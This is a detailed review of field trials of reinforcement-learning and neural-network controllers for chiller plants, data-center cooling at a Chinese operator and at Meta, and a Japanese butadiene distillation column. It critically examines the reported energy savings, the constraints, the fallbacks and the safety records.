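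BCOOLER's reward covered the chiller plant's energy but left out the fans that blow air through the building. A controller that saves plant energy by sending out slightly warmer water may make those fans use more, so measuring only the plant could overstate the saving. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) describes a related error. In its simulation of a controller that heated one zone of a building, only about a third of the apparent saving was real, because neighboring zones supplied the missing heat. BCOOLER avoided that particular error because it controlled a whole chiller plant.

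### Savings of 9% and 13%

BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13% less at the other. Rawat infers from the order in which the paper introduces the sites that the 9% was at the university and the 13% at the mixed-use building. He classifies the work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

Trane's rules were a fairly strong baseline because engineers had tuned them while preparing the plants for the trial. Luo and colleagues reasonably expect that BCOOLER would save more energy at an average plant. They report no margin of error for either percentage.

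In a published breakdown for one site, covering July 19 to November 1, 2021, BCOOLER saved more in cooler weather and at lower load. It still did better than the rules when the weather was hot and the load was high, but by less. The suggested explanation is that the controller has few choices when machines are near full capacity. Lazic and colleagues found the reverse pattern on Google's server floor, though with different equipment and a different measure. Both trials took place between seasons, so neither includes a whole summer, and a plant that uses most of its energy in hot weather might save a smaller share over the year.

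The savings grew during the trial. More training data is one possible reason, but the team was also fixing software, and autumn weather left more room to optimize. The graph of savings over time does not show how much each of the three contributed.

Part of the improvement came from BCOOLER running the cooling towers harder to reduce the chillers' work. At a set of times with similar weather, load and number of chillers, Trane's rules kept the condenser-water setpoint constant, while BCOOLER's setpoints were lower on average and coincided with lower total power use.

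Savings of this size are in line with other trials. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers on field tests in buildings. The reviewers, one of whom works at Trane, judged that 71% of the papers had used protocols that could give unreliable estimates. Among the commercial-building tests they considered reliable, the average cost saving, weighted by duration, was 13%. Only 13 of the 104 papers reported what the controller cost to install and run, or discussed the difficulties of doing so. Luo and colleagues discuss the difficulties at length but do not put a price on the labor, so a building owner can't tell from their trial whether a 9% saving would pay for it.

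### Keeping within the limits

BCOOLER met the state constraints most of the time, and Luo and colleagues call its rate comparable to that of Trane's controller. Their evidence is a chart of the individual constraints at one of the two sites, and the text gives no figures. The rate doesn't measure how far or for how long readings went past their limits. The claim that occupants were equally comfortable is based on these constraints rather than on a survey of occupants.

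Comparable performance is still a meaningful result. The conventional controller already used in these buildings also broke some of the limits, so it would have failed a standard of zero violations.

The plant automatically returned to Trane's rules if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than a tolerable amount or produced no action. Either the BCOOLER team or Trane could also switch it off if its recommendations made them uneasy. Trane's rules were the default, and the plant accepted BCOOLER's recommendations only after an operator had flipped a switch. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to flip it again. Neither the paper nor Google's account of its data centers gives the number of times any of this happened.

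### Predictions that did not depend on the action

The most serious failure was that early networks, trained on the records of Trane's rules, made predictions that did not meaningfully depend on the candidate action. When a controller uses such a network to compare 100,000 actions, the differences between the predictions are just noise.

The team's first remedy was to score each model on the problem. They worked out a few dozen relationships that a sound model should reproduce, such as the effect on energy use of moving a chiller's setpoint half a degree from 42°F, or of running one chiller instead of two. They took these from cooling engineers and from historical data, comparing only periods when load and other conditions were similar. For each relationship, they computed the gap between the expected effect and the effect the network predicted. They scaled the gaps to make them comparable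 and averaged them into one score, which became the main criterion for putting a new model into service.

This kind of test scores a network on how well it agrees with what engineers already believe, so it would penalize a network for finding a real but unexpected effect.

To improve the score, the team removed inputs, because a network given 176 readings can often find some combination that tracks energy use without involving the action. The engineers started with the settings that directly affect each prediction and added a few readings that they judged important and unlikely to mislead. They also split the network into separate branches, so that the prediction of water flow, for example, could use the flow setpoint and a few readings near the pump. The team accepted that these changes sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error.

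The networks still missed some effects, such as how the number of condenser-water pumps changed total energy use, although those pumps draw a lot of power. The team then trained only on the data BCOOLER had produced and dropped the records from Trane's controller, which were about ten times as plentiful. They reasoned that the controller's rules always changed certain things together, so no quantity of those records could separate the effects.

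This remedy takes time, because the useful data exist only after an imperfect controller has run the plant. Chervonyi and colleagues write that developers have to negotiate with facility managers over how much to experiment, and the managers often want the savings sooner. In this trial the facility manager expected BCOOLER to match the old rules within a few weeks. Running on alternate days, BCOOLER could collect only about 3,000 samples in three weeks.

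### Thermometers that disagreed

Besides drifting, the sensors stuck at one value, jumped or gave physically impossible readings. Some readings were in different units from the constants in the constraints. The engineers recalculated bad values from other measurements where they could, and dropped the rest from the training data. They made a checklist of the problems at the first site, which made the work at the second site much quicker.

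While BCOOLER was running, automatic checks caught many faults, and the program filled short gaps in the data with the sensor's last reading. People found other faults only by watching closely or after the plant had already taken control away from BCOOLER. Gradual drift is probably the hardest fault to detect automatically, because each new reading looks plausible next to the one before.

Luo and colleagues count BCOOLER's response to a sensor mismatch among its successes. The supply water was not allowed to exceed 45°F at the main thermometer. The thermometers inside the chillers read 2°F higher, so a chiller set to 45°F delivered water that measured 43°F at the main thermometer. BCOOLER set the chillers to 47°F, which brought the main reading to the 45°F limit.

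That was a success if the main thermometer was right, because BCOOLER had then stopped the plant from cooling the water 2°F more than it needed to. If the thermometers in the chillers were right, the water was at 47°F and the plant broke its limit without recording a violation, as in the invented example of action A. BCOOLER's data would look the same in both cases. Luo and colleagues don't report which thermometer was accurate, and only a check against a separate, calibrated instrument could have shown this.

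### Limits that conflicted or were too tight

Facility managers can usually tell by looking whether something is wrong. They had never had to write down all of these judgments in advance as inequalities, and the list they drew up with Trane and the BCOOLER team had faults.

At some steps, the constraints ruled out every candidate action. BCOOLER then handed the plant back to Trane's controller, and engineers later traced the conflict and corrected the constraints. As a hypothetical example, suppose one rule requires a chilled-water setpoint of 44°F or below in humid weather, and another forbids moving the setpoint by more than 1°F at a time. If the setpoint is at 46°F when the weather turns humid, every action breaks one of the two rules.

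Other limits left some actions available but ruled out good ones. The team found these by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of Trane's old rule-based controller. Several times, Trane's controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if it had been allowed to. Some state constraints were so tight that both controllers broke them. In each case the team worked with Trane to relax the limit.

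That was probably the right decision, since exceeding a limit isn't hazardous if the existing plant regularly does so without harm. But it complicates the results, because a looser limit makes it easier both to save energy and to comply, and the paper doesn't list which limits changed, by how much, or when.

To protect the machines, the chillers also could not switch on and off more than once in two hours. Before stopping one, a controller had to predict whether the others could carry the load for that long, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team therefore used engineering judgment and historical data to write rules for the number of running chillers, and left the remaining settings to BCOOLER's search. They did not let it control the order in which the chillers took turns, because balancing their running hours would have required planning over weeks.

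The controller that saved 9% and 13% was therefore partly hand-written. The new rules for the number of chillers could account for some of the saving, and Trane could in principle have added them to its own controller without a neural network.

### Why nobody could test the remedies separately

Luo and colleagues list eight remedies. Besides those described above, the list includes pruning the candidate actions and ignoring settings that don't apply when the plant is in free cooling. The usual way to find out which remedies mattered would be to remove one at a time and measure how much performance drops.

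Without a simulator or more varied records, each of those comparisons would have required alternating two versions of BCOOLER on the real plant for long enough to cover a range of weather and loads. At three months each, eight comparisons would have taken two years at one site. The plant would have changed in that time. Even during the trial, the software that turned BCOOLER's settings into equipment commands changed several times.

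In offline comparisons of some models, the team found that networks with separate branches matched the relationships engineers expected better than networks without them. These comparisons did not measure how much energy the branches saved.

Several of the same researchers built a simulator, which would make the missing comparisons easier to run. Chervonyi and colleagues combined equations for chillers, pumps and cooling towers with commercial fluid-flow software, and checked the simulator against data from a large cooling plant in the United States. The chiller equation followed the trends in the plant's measured power, but matching the measurements precisely required tuning the equation's coefficients.

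## Server halls in China and at Meta: learning from logs and from simulators

About one in twenty of BCOOLER's decisions was a small experiment on the building it was cooling. A server hall is a worse place to experiment because overheating can disrupt the servers, so two projects trained their controllers without experimenting in one. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller only on the records of a commercial data center in China. Meta trained one in a simulator of its own buildings. Both controllers then controlled the cooling in working halls in closed loop.

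### Long records of a narrow routine

The Chinese data center hosts the servers of a large video-sharing website. Most of the research team worked at Tsinghua University. Four of the thirteen authors worked for Global Data Solutions, which also helped fund the project and supported the experiments.

The controller runs 10 or 11 cooling units per room, of the same kind as those in the system that Lazic and colleagues tested at Google. Every five minutes it reads about 80 variables, including temperatures and humidity around the server racks, air and water temperatures at each unit, and the servers' power draw. It then directly commands the fan speed and valve opening of every unit instead of choosing setpoints, which means 22 numbers in a room with 11 units.

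The team had 20 months of records from Room A, or about 180,000 samples, and 15 months from Room B, or about 140,000. But PID controllers had run the units as a group and operators had seldom changed the setpoints, so the fan speeds and valve openings stayed within narrow ranges. The records therefore contained little information about what other settings would do.

### Getting more out of thin data

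The team models the room with a graph network whose nodes are sensors and cooling units. Links join neighboring sensors and connect sensors to the units that affect them. Engineers already know these links, so the model does not have to learn from nearly constant data that a unit at one end of the room hardly affects an aisle at the other. When Zhan and colleagues removed the graph structure, prediction errors rose, especially for predictions several steps ahead.

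The model compresses the readings and the action into two shorter lists of numbers, z and a. A forward model f predicts how z will change in one step. A reverse model g starts from the later state and estimates the change that leads back to the earlier one. Training penalizes the squared size of

f(z, a) + g(z + f(z, a), a)

which is zero when a step forward and a step back end where they began. Zhan and colleagues call this time-reversal symmetry, after the principle that the basic laws of physics are the same in both directions of time. Cooling itself is not reversible, since heat does not flow back from cold air into a hot server, but the penalty only requires two learned models to agree with each other.

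This check helps when data is sparse because it needs no recorded outcome. An engineer can measure prediction error only for actions in the log, but can compute the round trip for any action. If the two models disagree about an untried action, the log probably contains little relevant data. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both models were trained on the same records and may share an error.

The team trained the policy π to maximize the average, over the recorded states s, of

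λ·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − L

Here Q is the predicted total of future rewards, a is now the action that the old controllers took in that state, and L is the round-trip penalty for the new action. The squared term keeps the policy close to the logged actions. With a tiny λ, the policy would mostly copy the PID controllers, while with a huge λ it would favor actions with high Q, even though Q is least reliable for actions nobody has tried. The team tried several strengths and found that a moderate increase saved more energy.

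Q also has a much longer horizon than BCOOLER's 15 minutes. A reward's weight falls by 1% with each five-minute step, so a reward eight hours away still has more than a third of its full weight.

### A price on overheating

The reward for one step is

r = r₀ − β₁·Σf³ − β₂·Σln(1 + exp(T − T\*)) − β₃·Σo − β₄·Σln(1 + exp(L − L\*))

In this formula, f is a unit's fan speed, o is its valve opening, and L is the temperature of the air leaving it, which has a limit of L\*. T is the temperature at a sensor in a cold aisle, where the servers draw in their air, and its limit T\* is 25°C in these rooms. The constant r₀ only keeps the reward positive. The reward penalizes the controller for fan power, warm aisles, chilled-water use and warm air leaving the unit.

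The penalty for one sensor rises smoothly, from 0.05 at three degrees below the limit to 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above it, so a large enough saving elsewhere can outweigh it, even at 26°C. BCOOLER instead rejected any action that it predicted would break a limit, however much energy the action would have saved.

The weights determine how strongly the penalty deters overheating. Zhan and colleagues set each weight so that its term would average 1 over the recorded data. Suppose a room has 20 sensors that always read 22°C in the log. If one of them rises to 26°C, the penalty goes from 1 to 2.3, and even switching off every fan would not offset the increase. If the sensors had always read 24.5°C in the log, one sensor's rise to 26°C would add only 0.09, which running all the fans about 3% slower would offset. A controller trained on data from a hall that has always run close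 to its limit is therefore penalized less for exceeding it.

These calculations use degrees Celsius. Before training, the team rescaled temperatures, mapping 1°C to 0 and 40°C to 1, and calculated the weights from the preprocessed data. If the formula also used the rescaled temperatures, the penalty would be almost linear near the limit, and the hot sensor in the first example would add only 0.004.

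The team tested larger weights, though on a small test installation. It multiplied β₂ by 5 and by 10, and ran each version for six hours at low load and six at high load. All the versions stayed below the temperature limit, and their energy use showed no consistent trend. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the reward needs little tuning. But the temperature may never have come close enough to the limit for the weight to matter, in which case the test doesn't show what the penalty would do in an emergency. The researchers acknowledge that penalties may not ensure safety under some special conditions, and propose stricter handling of constraints as future work.

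### Where the saving came from

The learned policy generally ran the fans slower and opened the water valves slightly wider. Fan power varies with the cube of speed, so a fan at 90% speed uses about 73% of its full power (0.9³ = 0.729). If all the fans slowed equally, a saving of 14–21% would take a speed reduction of only 5–8%.

The 14–21% is the reduction in the energy that the cooling units used for each unit of energy that the servers used:

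| Units under the learned policy | Period in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (all PID) | May 5–6, 14 daytime hours | 4.32–4.42% | 6.03–6.04% |
| 4 | May 7–9, 21.5 daytime hours | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| 6 | September 23–29 | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| All | 24 hours in November (A); 55 hours from October 30 (B) | 3.40% | 4.85% |

The largest savings, 20% and 21%, come from comparing autumn days with two days in May. Server rooms depend less on the weather than chiller plants do, and the team chose periods with similar server loads, but equipment and incoming water can change in six months. The May comparisons are closer in time and show savings of 14–18%. Controlling four units with the policy achieved about three quarters of the eventual saving, which suggests diminishing returns from adding the rest.

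In a longer test on four units in Room B, the policy was in control for two weeks and PID for the next two. The policy used less energy than PID at every level of server load, and the difference grew as the load rose. This is better evidence than tests lasting a few afternoons, though switching controllers on alternating days, as Luo and colleagues did, would have been a stronger design.

The baseline was the units' default PID control, under which some fans ran at almost constant speed for long periods. An engineer might have achieved part of the saving by turning those fans down. The experiments in the two rooms did not include a retuned PID controller.

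Zhan and colleagues describe the result as a 14–21% saving in the data center's cooling system, but the figure covers only the units in the room, not the chillers, pumps and cooling towers that supply their water. The saving equaled about 1% of the servers' energy use. Because the policy used more water flow to save fan power, it could have increased energy use in the equipment outside the room. Before-and-after tests in each room found no noticeable change in the speed of the chilled-water pumps or the temperature of the incoming water, but the team did not report the chillers' power.

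### Safeguards, and 2,000 hours without a violation

The data-center operator at first let the policy control only four units per room, then extended this to six and later to all of them as the tests went well. Early on, the units still under PID control could presumably have responded if an aisle had started to overheat.

Before deployment, the team tested candidate policies on recorded data and inspected their outputs without connecting them to the equipment. During operation, the software filtered out faulty sensor readings. It also averaged the policy's latest output with the previous four, which prevents sudden jumps but delays the response to a real emergency. If the policy's output jumped from 50% to 100% fan speed after a surge in load, the averaged commands would be 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100%, and the last would come 20 minutes after the first.

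A server inside the data center then wrote the commands directly to the cooling units over Modbus, a common industrial protocol. Zhan and colleagues mention no hard check on these commands and no automatic return to PID control. The data center may have had such protections, but the published design relies mostly on the policy having learned to avoid overheating.

The team reported no violation of a temperature or operating limit in more than 2,000 hours of experiments. That is a good record, but the period is short for measuring rare events. If violations occurred independently and at a constant rate, the true rate could still be as high as about 13 a year, at 95% confidence. The PID controllers also stayed below 25°C during their two weeks, so the record shows that the policy saved energy with no observed loss of safety, but not that it was safer than the PID controllers.

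### Comparisons on 22 servers

The operator would not have accepted experiments that might overheat its customers' machines, so the team built a testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit. The team lowered the temperature limit to 22°C to make the task harder and ran each method for six hours at each of three loads. The competing methods included the unit's PID controller, the MPC of Lazic and colleagues, and several other RL methods.

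Two of the RL methods used little energy but let the cold aisle exceed its temperature limit. One was conservative Q-learning, which discourages only actions missing from the log, and a logged action can still provide too little cooling for the heat in the room. The other, CCA, normally learns by interacting with a simulator. Zhan and colleagues gave it only recorded data, so its failure is weak evidence of how it performs when used as intended. They report that their own method was the most efficient at every load and never exceeded the limit. The efficiency claim makes sense only if it excludes the methods that overheated.

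The testbed's cooling unit, unlike those in the real rooms, had its own compressor, and the policies chose a single air-temperature setpoint instead of 22 fan speeds and valve openings. With only one unit, the test could not show how well a method coordinates several. The team had also deliberately recorded more varied conditions on the testbed, which should have made learning from the log easier for every method.

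### Meta's simulated halls

In a description of its simulator, Meta (2022) argued that models fitted to sensor records predict normal operation very well but may fail outside the conditions in those records. Its engineers therefore built the simulator from equations for heat and airflow, the building's shape and materials, the efficiency of its equipment and the existing control rules. The simulator takes in weather, server load and setpoints over time, and calculates temperatures, air pressures and energy use.

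To test the simulator, Meta replayed a February 2021 storm in Texas, when the outdoor temperature fell to −2°F. The engineers gave the simulator the starting conditions and then 15 days of outdoor conditions, server load and setpoints. The simulated temperature of the air supplied to the servers differed from the measured one by 0.5°F on average. On 24 random dates in 2021, the average error was 1.3°F.

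Those errors are small, but the test was fairly easy because the building's control system holds the supply air close to a setpoint, which the simulator received as an input. A model that always predicted the setpoint would also have scored well whenever the real controls were working. The simulator also reproduced the command to the dampers that mix hot and cold air, which was harder to predict because it swung between 15% and 100%, though Meta gave no error figure for it. Neither test measured how well the simulator predicts cold-aisle temperatures when the fans deliver less air than usual, and a controller that saves fan power needs that prediction.

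In its 2024 account of the controller, Meta wrote that most of its data centers cooled their servers with outside air. Fans push the air through filters and, in hot or dry weather, past a water mist. Separate control loops set the air's temperature, humidity and flow. The old logic used a simple formula to calculate the airflow setpoint from the server load, the cold-aisle temperature and the pressure difference between the cold and hot aisles. The learned policy replaces that formula and outputs only the airflow setpoint.

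Training began from conditions in the historical data. The program tried different airflow setpoints in the simulator, which predicted the next state and the reward for each. The program then collected the best pairs of state and action and trained the policy to reproduce them. Bad choices in the simulator could not affect a real hall, and the engineers could include weather that had not yet occurred at any hall. Some chemical plants have used controllers trained in simulators for similar reasons.

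The policy had to save energy and water while either limiting the temperature rise in the cold aisle or keeping the air pressure there above that of the hot aisle. If the pressure falls too low, hot exhaust air leaks back to the servers' intakes. Meta did not give the reward formula, so it is unclear whether Meta set these conditions as hard limits or penalized violations, as Zhan and colleagues did.

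### The pilot and what followed

In 2021, Meta let the policy set the airflow directly at one data-center region. Meta reported average reductions of 20% in supply-fan energy and 4% in water use over about two years of varied weather. A 20% fan-energy saving requires only about 7% less airflow under the cube law. Water use fell less because the system uses water only when the air needs cooling or humidifying.

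Meta published a one-week graph of the policy's airflow setpoint alongside the old formula's, and reported that temperatures stayed within specification. It did not explain how it calculated the 20% saving. It may have compared the two setpoints at each moment and converted the difference into fan energy. That would remove the effect of the weather, but it could overstate the saving because the old formula uses the cold-aisle temperature. If the new policy lets the aisle get warmer, the old formula may give a higher setpoint than it would have if it had been controlling the hall.

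Meta said in 2024 that it was extending the method to its existing data centers and planned to use it in its new data centers for AI. *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), an article on Meta's website, reports that the company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centers. The article doesn't give the number of sites and repeats the savings from the pilot, so whether other sites save as much is still unknown. It mentions the learned controller only for air-cooled halls, but most of Meta's newest AI data centers cool their servers with liquid.

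### Which source of experience to trust

Zhan and colleagues argue that accurate simulators of server rooms are so hard to build that policies trained in them are hardly deployable. Meta had by then been running such a policy for about three years, but on a different problem. Its policy chose one airflow setpoint, in buildings whose design and control rules the company knew in detail. The Chinese policy coordinated up to 11 cooling units, and a simulator for it would have had to predict how each unit affected each aisle.

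The methods also overlap. Meta started its simulations from recorded conditions, and Zhan and colleagues built some knowledge of the room into a model that otherwise learned from the log. But Meta's controller still depends on the accuracy of the simulator's physics, and Zhan and colleagues' controller depends on the log covering the conditions it will encounter.

A controller can fail under a new server load, whether it learned from logs or from a simulator. *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast that AI training will raise the average power of a server rack from 8 kW to 30 kW by 2027. An operator might, for example, fill one row of an old hall with 30 kW racks.

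A policy trained on the log would receive power readings and temperatures unlike any in its data. It was trained to stay close to the fan speeds that suited 8 kW racks. This normally keeps it cautious, but with the new racks it could lead the policy to supply too little air. The penalty for overheating would not correct this, because it applies only during training. Zhan and colleagues suggest retraining every few months on new data, but the hall has to run with the new racks before those data exist.

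Engineers could add the 30 kW racks to a simulator and train a policy before installing them, but the policy would also learn from any errors in the simulation. Meta's thermal simulator calculates conditions for a room or a row, so a single rack that draws in its own exhaust air may not show up in the average. The policy would then learn to supply too little air for that rack, and nothing during training would reveal the mistake. The same could happen if engineers installed the racks without updating the simulator.

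Li and colleagues simulated changes of this kind over 40 days, tightening or loosening the temperature limits on day 14 and changing the number of servers on day 28. A controller trained for one configuration exceeded its limits by up to 4°C during the ten days it took to retrain. Their own system, which generates a new policy for each configuration from examples prepared in advance, stayed within about 0.1°C. They designed the comparison and ran it entirely in simulation, so it shows that the problem is plausible but not how often it happens in real halls. Their system only interpolates between the loads and limits it was trained on, so its training would not cover a rack hotter than any in its examples.

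## A butadiene column in Japan and a gas plant in Saudi Arabia

At Yokkaichi in Japan, a machine-learning controller runs part of a distillation column. Like Meta's, it was trained in a simulator. It sets valves directly instead of passing a setpoint to a PID loop, and it took over from human operators. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was the elastomers business of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. The Japanese control-systems maker Yokogawa supplied the controller and has since installed the same algorithm at a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Almost all the evidence on both installations comes from Yokogawa and its customers.

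### Two valves, every fifteen minutes

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Heat at the bottom of a distillation column drives the more volatile components upward as vapor, while the rest runs down as liquid. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as some of the hydrocarbons mixed with it, so separating them takes a lot of heat. The Yokkaichi column uses waste heat and steam, and the steam costs money.

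Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level, because fluctuations can spoil the product, and they had to use as much of the waste heat as possible. They did both by adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. That figure comes from Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a report on a talk that Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials gave at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. Yokogawa sponsored the coverage.

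The plant's staff had already tried and failed to automate the valves with the DCS and with advanced process control, the industry's name for MPC and related methods. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story with staff interviews, attributes the failure to outside influences such as the weather. A PID loop ties one measurement to one valve, and two such loops can work against each other if each valve affects both the level and the heat. MPC can coordinate several valves, so its failure is more surprising. Yokogawa doesn't describe the attempt, and the cause may have been a poor model of the column rather than a limit of the method.

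Sakura said that the team did not want to replace PID or MPC where they already worked well. It looked for a task that still needed frequent manual work, had a clear objective and useful data, and mattered for stability, quality and energy use. This was sensible, since replacing a loop that works adds risk for little gain. But the team therefore chose a task where a new controller had the most room to improve on existing practice, so the savings at Yokkaichi are a poor guide to what the same algorithm would achieve on a well-tuned loop.

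### Factorial kernel dynamic policy programming

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm together and published it in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018). The name, usually shortened to FKDPP, combines three ideas.

Dynamic policy programming is a form of RL in which the policy changes gradually. The policy gives each possible action a probability. Every round of training looks for a new policy π that does well without departing far from the previous one, π̄. *Goal-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration for Robotic Cloth Manipulation* (2022), a robotics paper that builds on the method, gives the quantity to maximize in each state s. Slightly condensed, it is

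Σ π(a|s)·[r + γV(s′) − (1/η)·ln(π(a|s)/π̄(a|s))]

The sum runs over the actions a. The first part of the bracket is the action's score, which is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value V of the next state s′. The second part penalizes making an action more likely than it was before, and the constant η sets the penalty's weight. The solution is to multiply each action's old probability by e raised to the power η × score, then rescale the results so they add up to one.

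As a made-up example, suppose the old policy was equally likely to open a valve slightly or leave it alone, and that opening it scores one point more. The new policy then opens the valve 52% of the time when η is 0.1, 73% of the time when η is 1, and almost always when η is 10.

Small steps help because an action may score best only as a result of an error. Under the multiplying rule, the probabilities after many rounds depend on the sum of all the scores so far, so an overestimate in one round and an underestimate in the next partly cancel out. *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010) proves a bound on how much such errors can reduce performance.

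The penalty limits only how much the policy changes from one round of training to the next. A fully trained policy may still command a large, sudden valve movement if training favored one, so the plant needs separate limits on what the controller can do.

The kernel is a way to estimate the value of states that training never visited. A table with an entry for every state is hopeless, because ten sensor readings divided into ten bands each already give ten billion combinations. A kernel method stores a sample of states s₁, s₂ and so on, and estimates

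V(s) ≈ w₁·k(s, s₁) + w₂·k(s, s₂) + …

where k is close to 1 when two states are almost alike and close to 0 when they are very different. Training finds the weights w. The work now grows with the number of stored samples, not with the number of conceivable states. In its basic form, the estimate for a state unlike any of the samples is close to zero whatever the true value, so it says nothing useful about conditions far from those in training. Yokogawa defines its "autonomous control AI" as able to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", and with this method the extent depends on how varied the simulated training was.

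Factoring makes a large number of possible actions easier to handle by splitting the problem into parts. If each valve can move in five ways, two valves have 25 joint moves and ten valves have almost 10 million. Scoring each valve's moves separately, which is one way to factor the problem, leaves 50 scores for ten valves. However, separate scores can miss the effects of combined moves, such as when opening either of two valves would be right but opening both would be too much.

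Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) write in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* that a whole plant needs a method of this kind because learning to control its many units takes a vast number of samples and a prohibitive amount of computation. Their simulated plant makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and adhesives. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) describes what is probably the same simulator. That simulator has eight sections, from the raw-material feed to the final separation, with two recycling streams, and it can reproduce 36 malfunctions, including failed pumps and heavy rain.

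A later version by the same group replaced the kernel with random features, a fixed number of randomly chosen functions that approximate it, so that the calculation no longer grows with the number of samples. In *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, Zhu, Takami and colleagues (2022) designed it to improve with every round of training even when the training parameters are badly chosen. They tested this version on the vinyl acetate process too.

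These studies show that the method can handle a large simulated plant, but Yokkaichi was a smaller problem, and with only two valves the factoring can't have mattered much. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), a survey that covers the vinyl acetate work, gives other reasons to prefer RL to MPC. A trained policy responds to whatever state the plant is in, whereas an optimizer produces a fixed plan, though MPC's constant replanning removes much of that advantage. Also, an optimization that allows for random disturbances can become too large to solve in time. That could have applied at Yokkaichi, where weather was the main complaint, but nobody has published a comparison of the two methods on this column.

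### From simulator to closed loop

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from a Japanese economy ministry program that promotes industrial safety. Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa and Masataka Masutani of the plant's production engineering department already knew each other from a committee that wrote guidelines for the ministry on judging the reliability of AI in plant safety. Their teams took about 17 months to reach closed-loop control.

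They first built a dynamic simulator of the column from plant data and trained the policy in it. In the companies' 2022 announcement, published by Digital Refining as *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant*, Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute credited FKDPP with finding a robust policy in a limited number of learning trials. Needing fewer trials saves time even in a simulator, because a model of a slow process takes a while to run.

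Engineers then compared the policy's actions with plant data and their own knowledge to judge its safety and likely energy benefit. If they found its behavior hard to explain, or the benefit unclear, they returned to the training step. This review favors policies that engineers already understand, as does the list of expected effects that Luo and colleagues used to score their networks.

For about six months after that, the policy ran in advisory mode. Operators reviewed the valve settings it recommended and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. Carrying out recommendations by hand had been too much work at Google, but the Yokkaichi operators were already adjusting the valves every 15 minutes, so reading a recommendation first added little work.

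Advisory mode tests a policy on the real column, with the real sensors and weather, but only the recommendations that operators accept reach the valves. The column therefore never goes through the states that a long, uninterrupted run of the policy's own choices would produce. The operators' later reactions suggest that advisory mode did miss some of the controller's behavior. In closed loop, the controller moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of, even though they had been reading its advice for half a year.

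In the final stage the controller commanded the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active, and operators could stop the AI at any time. Sakura said that the model "was never the only safety barrier". Yokogawa and ENEOS have described the rule-based limits only in general terms, without giving the permitted valve positions or rates of change, so an outsider can't judge how much harm a bad command could do before an interlock acted.

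The staff said that if things went wrong they could stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation, which for these two valves meant manual control by an operator. Luo and colleagues' chiller plants had a complete rule-based controller as a backup, but at Yokkaichi earlier attempts to automate the valves had failed, which was the reason for the project. If the AI stops, an operator has to resume a job that used to need attention every 15 minutes, and operators who no longer do it daily may lose practice.

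### Thirty-five days

The controller ran the column for 840 hours, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Control Global reports that operators never took over manually and that all product met its specification.

This was an achievement for a first closed-loop trial, but 35 days is a short record, and all of them were in winter. By the same calculation as for the Chinese data center's 2,000 hours, the true rate of takeovers could be as high as 31 a year, at 95% confidence.

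The AI also ran without a takeover partly because people chose not to stop it. In Yokogawa's customer story, a member of the production team recalled that several operators phoned during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, because its unfamiliar valve movements made them nervous. Nobody stopped it and nothing bad happened, so their worry seems to have been unnecessary. But the trial aimed for an unbroken run, which gave everyone involved a reason to wait longer before intervening. Operators who feel they need to ask first may ask too late when the worry is justified.

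Yokogawa and JSR called the run a world first. The claim covers only AI that directly changes the outputs to valves in a chemical plant, and in 2022 it was based on Yokogawa's own market survey.

### A year, and then four

The controller went back into service after a scheduled maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced in March 2023 that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it. By then it had controlled the column for almost a year. Outside temperatures had varied by about 40°C between winter and summer, and the feed's composition had changed from day to day. Yokogawa reported stable levels and good product quality throughout.

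The seasonal range is probably the best evidence in the announcement. The earlier automation had failed to handle the weather, and twelve months of operation would likely have revealed any errors in how the simulator modeled the weather's effects.

Yokogawa also claimed that the "same AI control model" could stay in use after engineers had modified the plant during the shutdown. Matsubara took this as a sign of robustness. But according to the customer story, a new and more stable version of the model began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown. Yokogawa had revised it based on the controller's behavior and on data analyses by the plant's staff. Both accounts could be true if the old model ran for a while before the new one replaced it, or if "same" in the announcement meant only the same algorithm. Either way, the year of operation is weak evidence that one trained policy can keep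 working after changes to a plant without attention from engineers.

At the 2026 conference Sakura said that the technology had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without any problem related to the model. Four years without a failure would put the rate below one a year at the same confidence, a much stronger result than the 35 days allow. That result depends on what ENEOS counts as a problem related to the model. Sakura's figure covers the whole installation, including any new versions the team has installed, and Control Global's report doesn't include how often operators switched the controller off or how often it reached one of its limits.

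In the customer story, the plant's staff said the controller held the level within 5% of the target, but they wanted to reach about 2%. They were building a new model to do so and planned to return to the existing one if the new one failed, which gives them a second fallback besides manual control.

### What fell by 40%

In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa reported a 40% reduction in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. A footnote limits the figure to the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level". Later accounts, including the customer story and Control Global's report, repeat the figure without the footnote.

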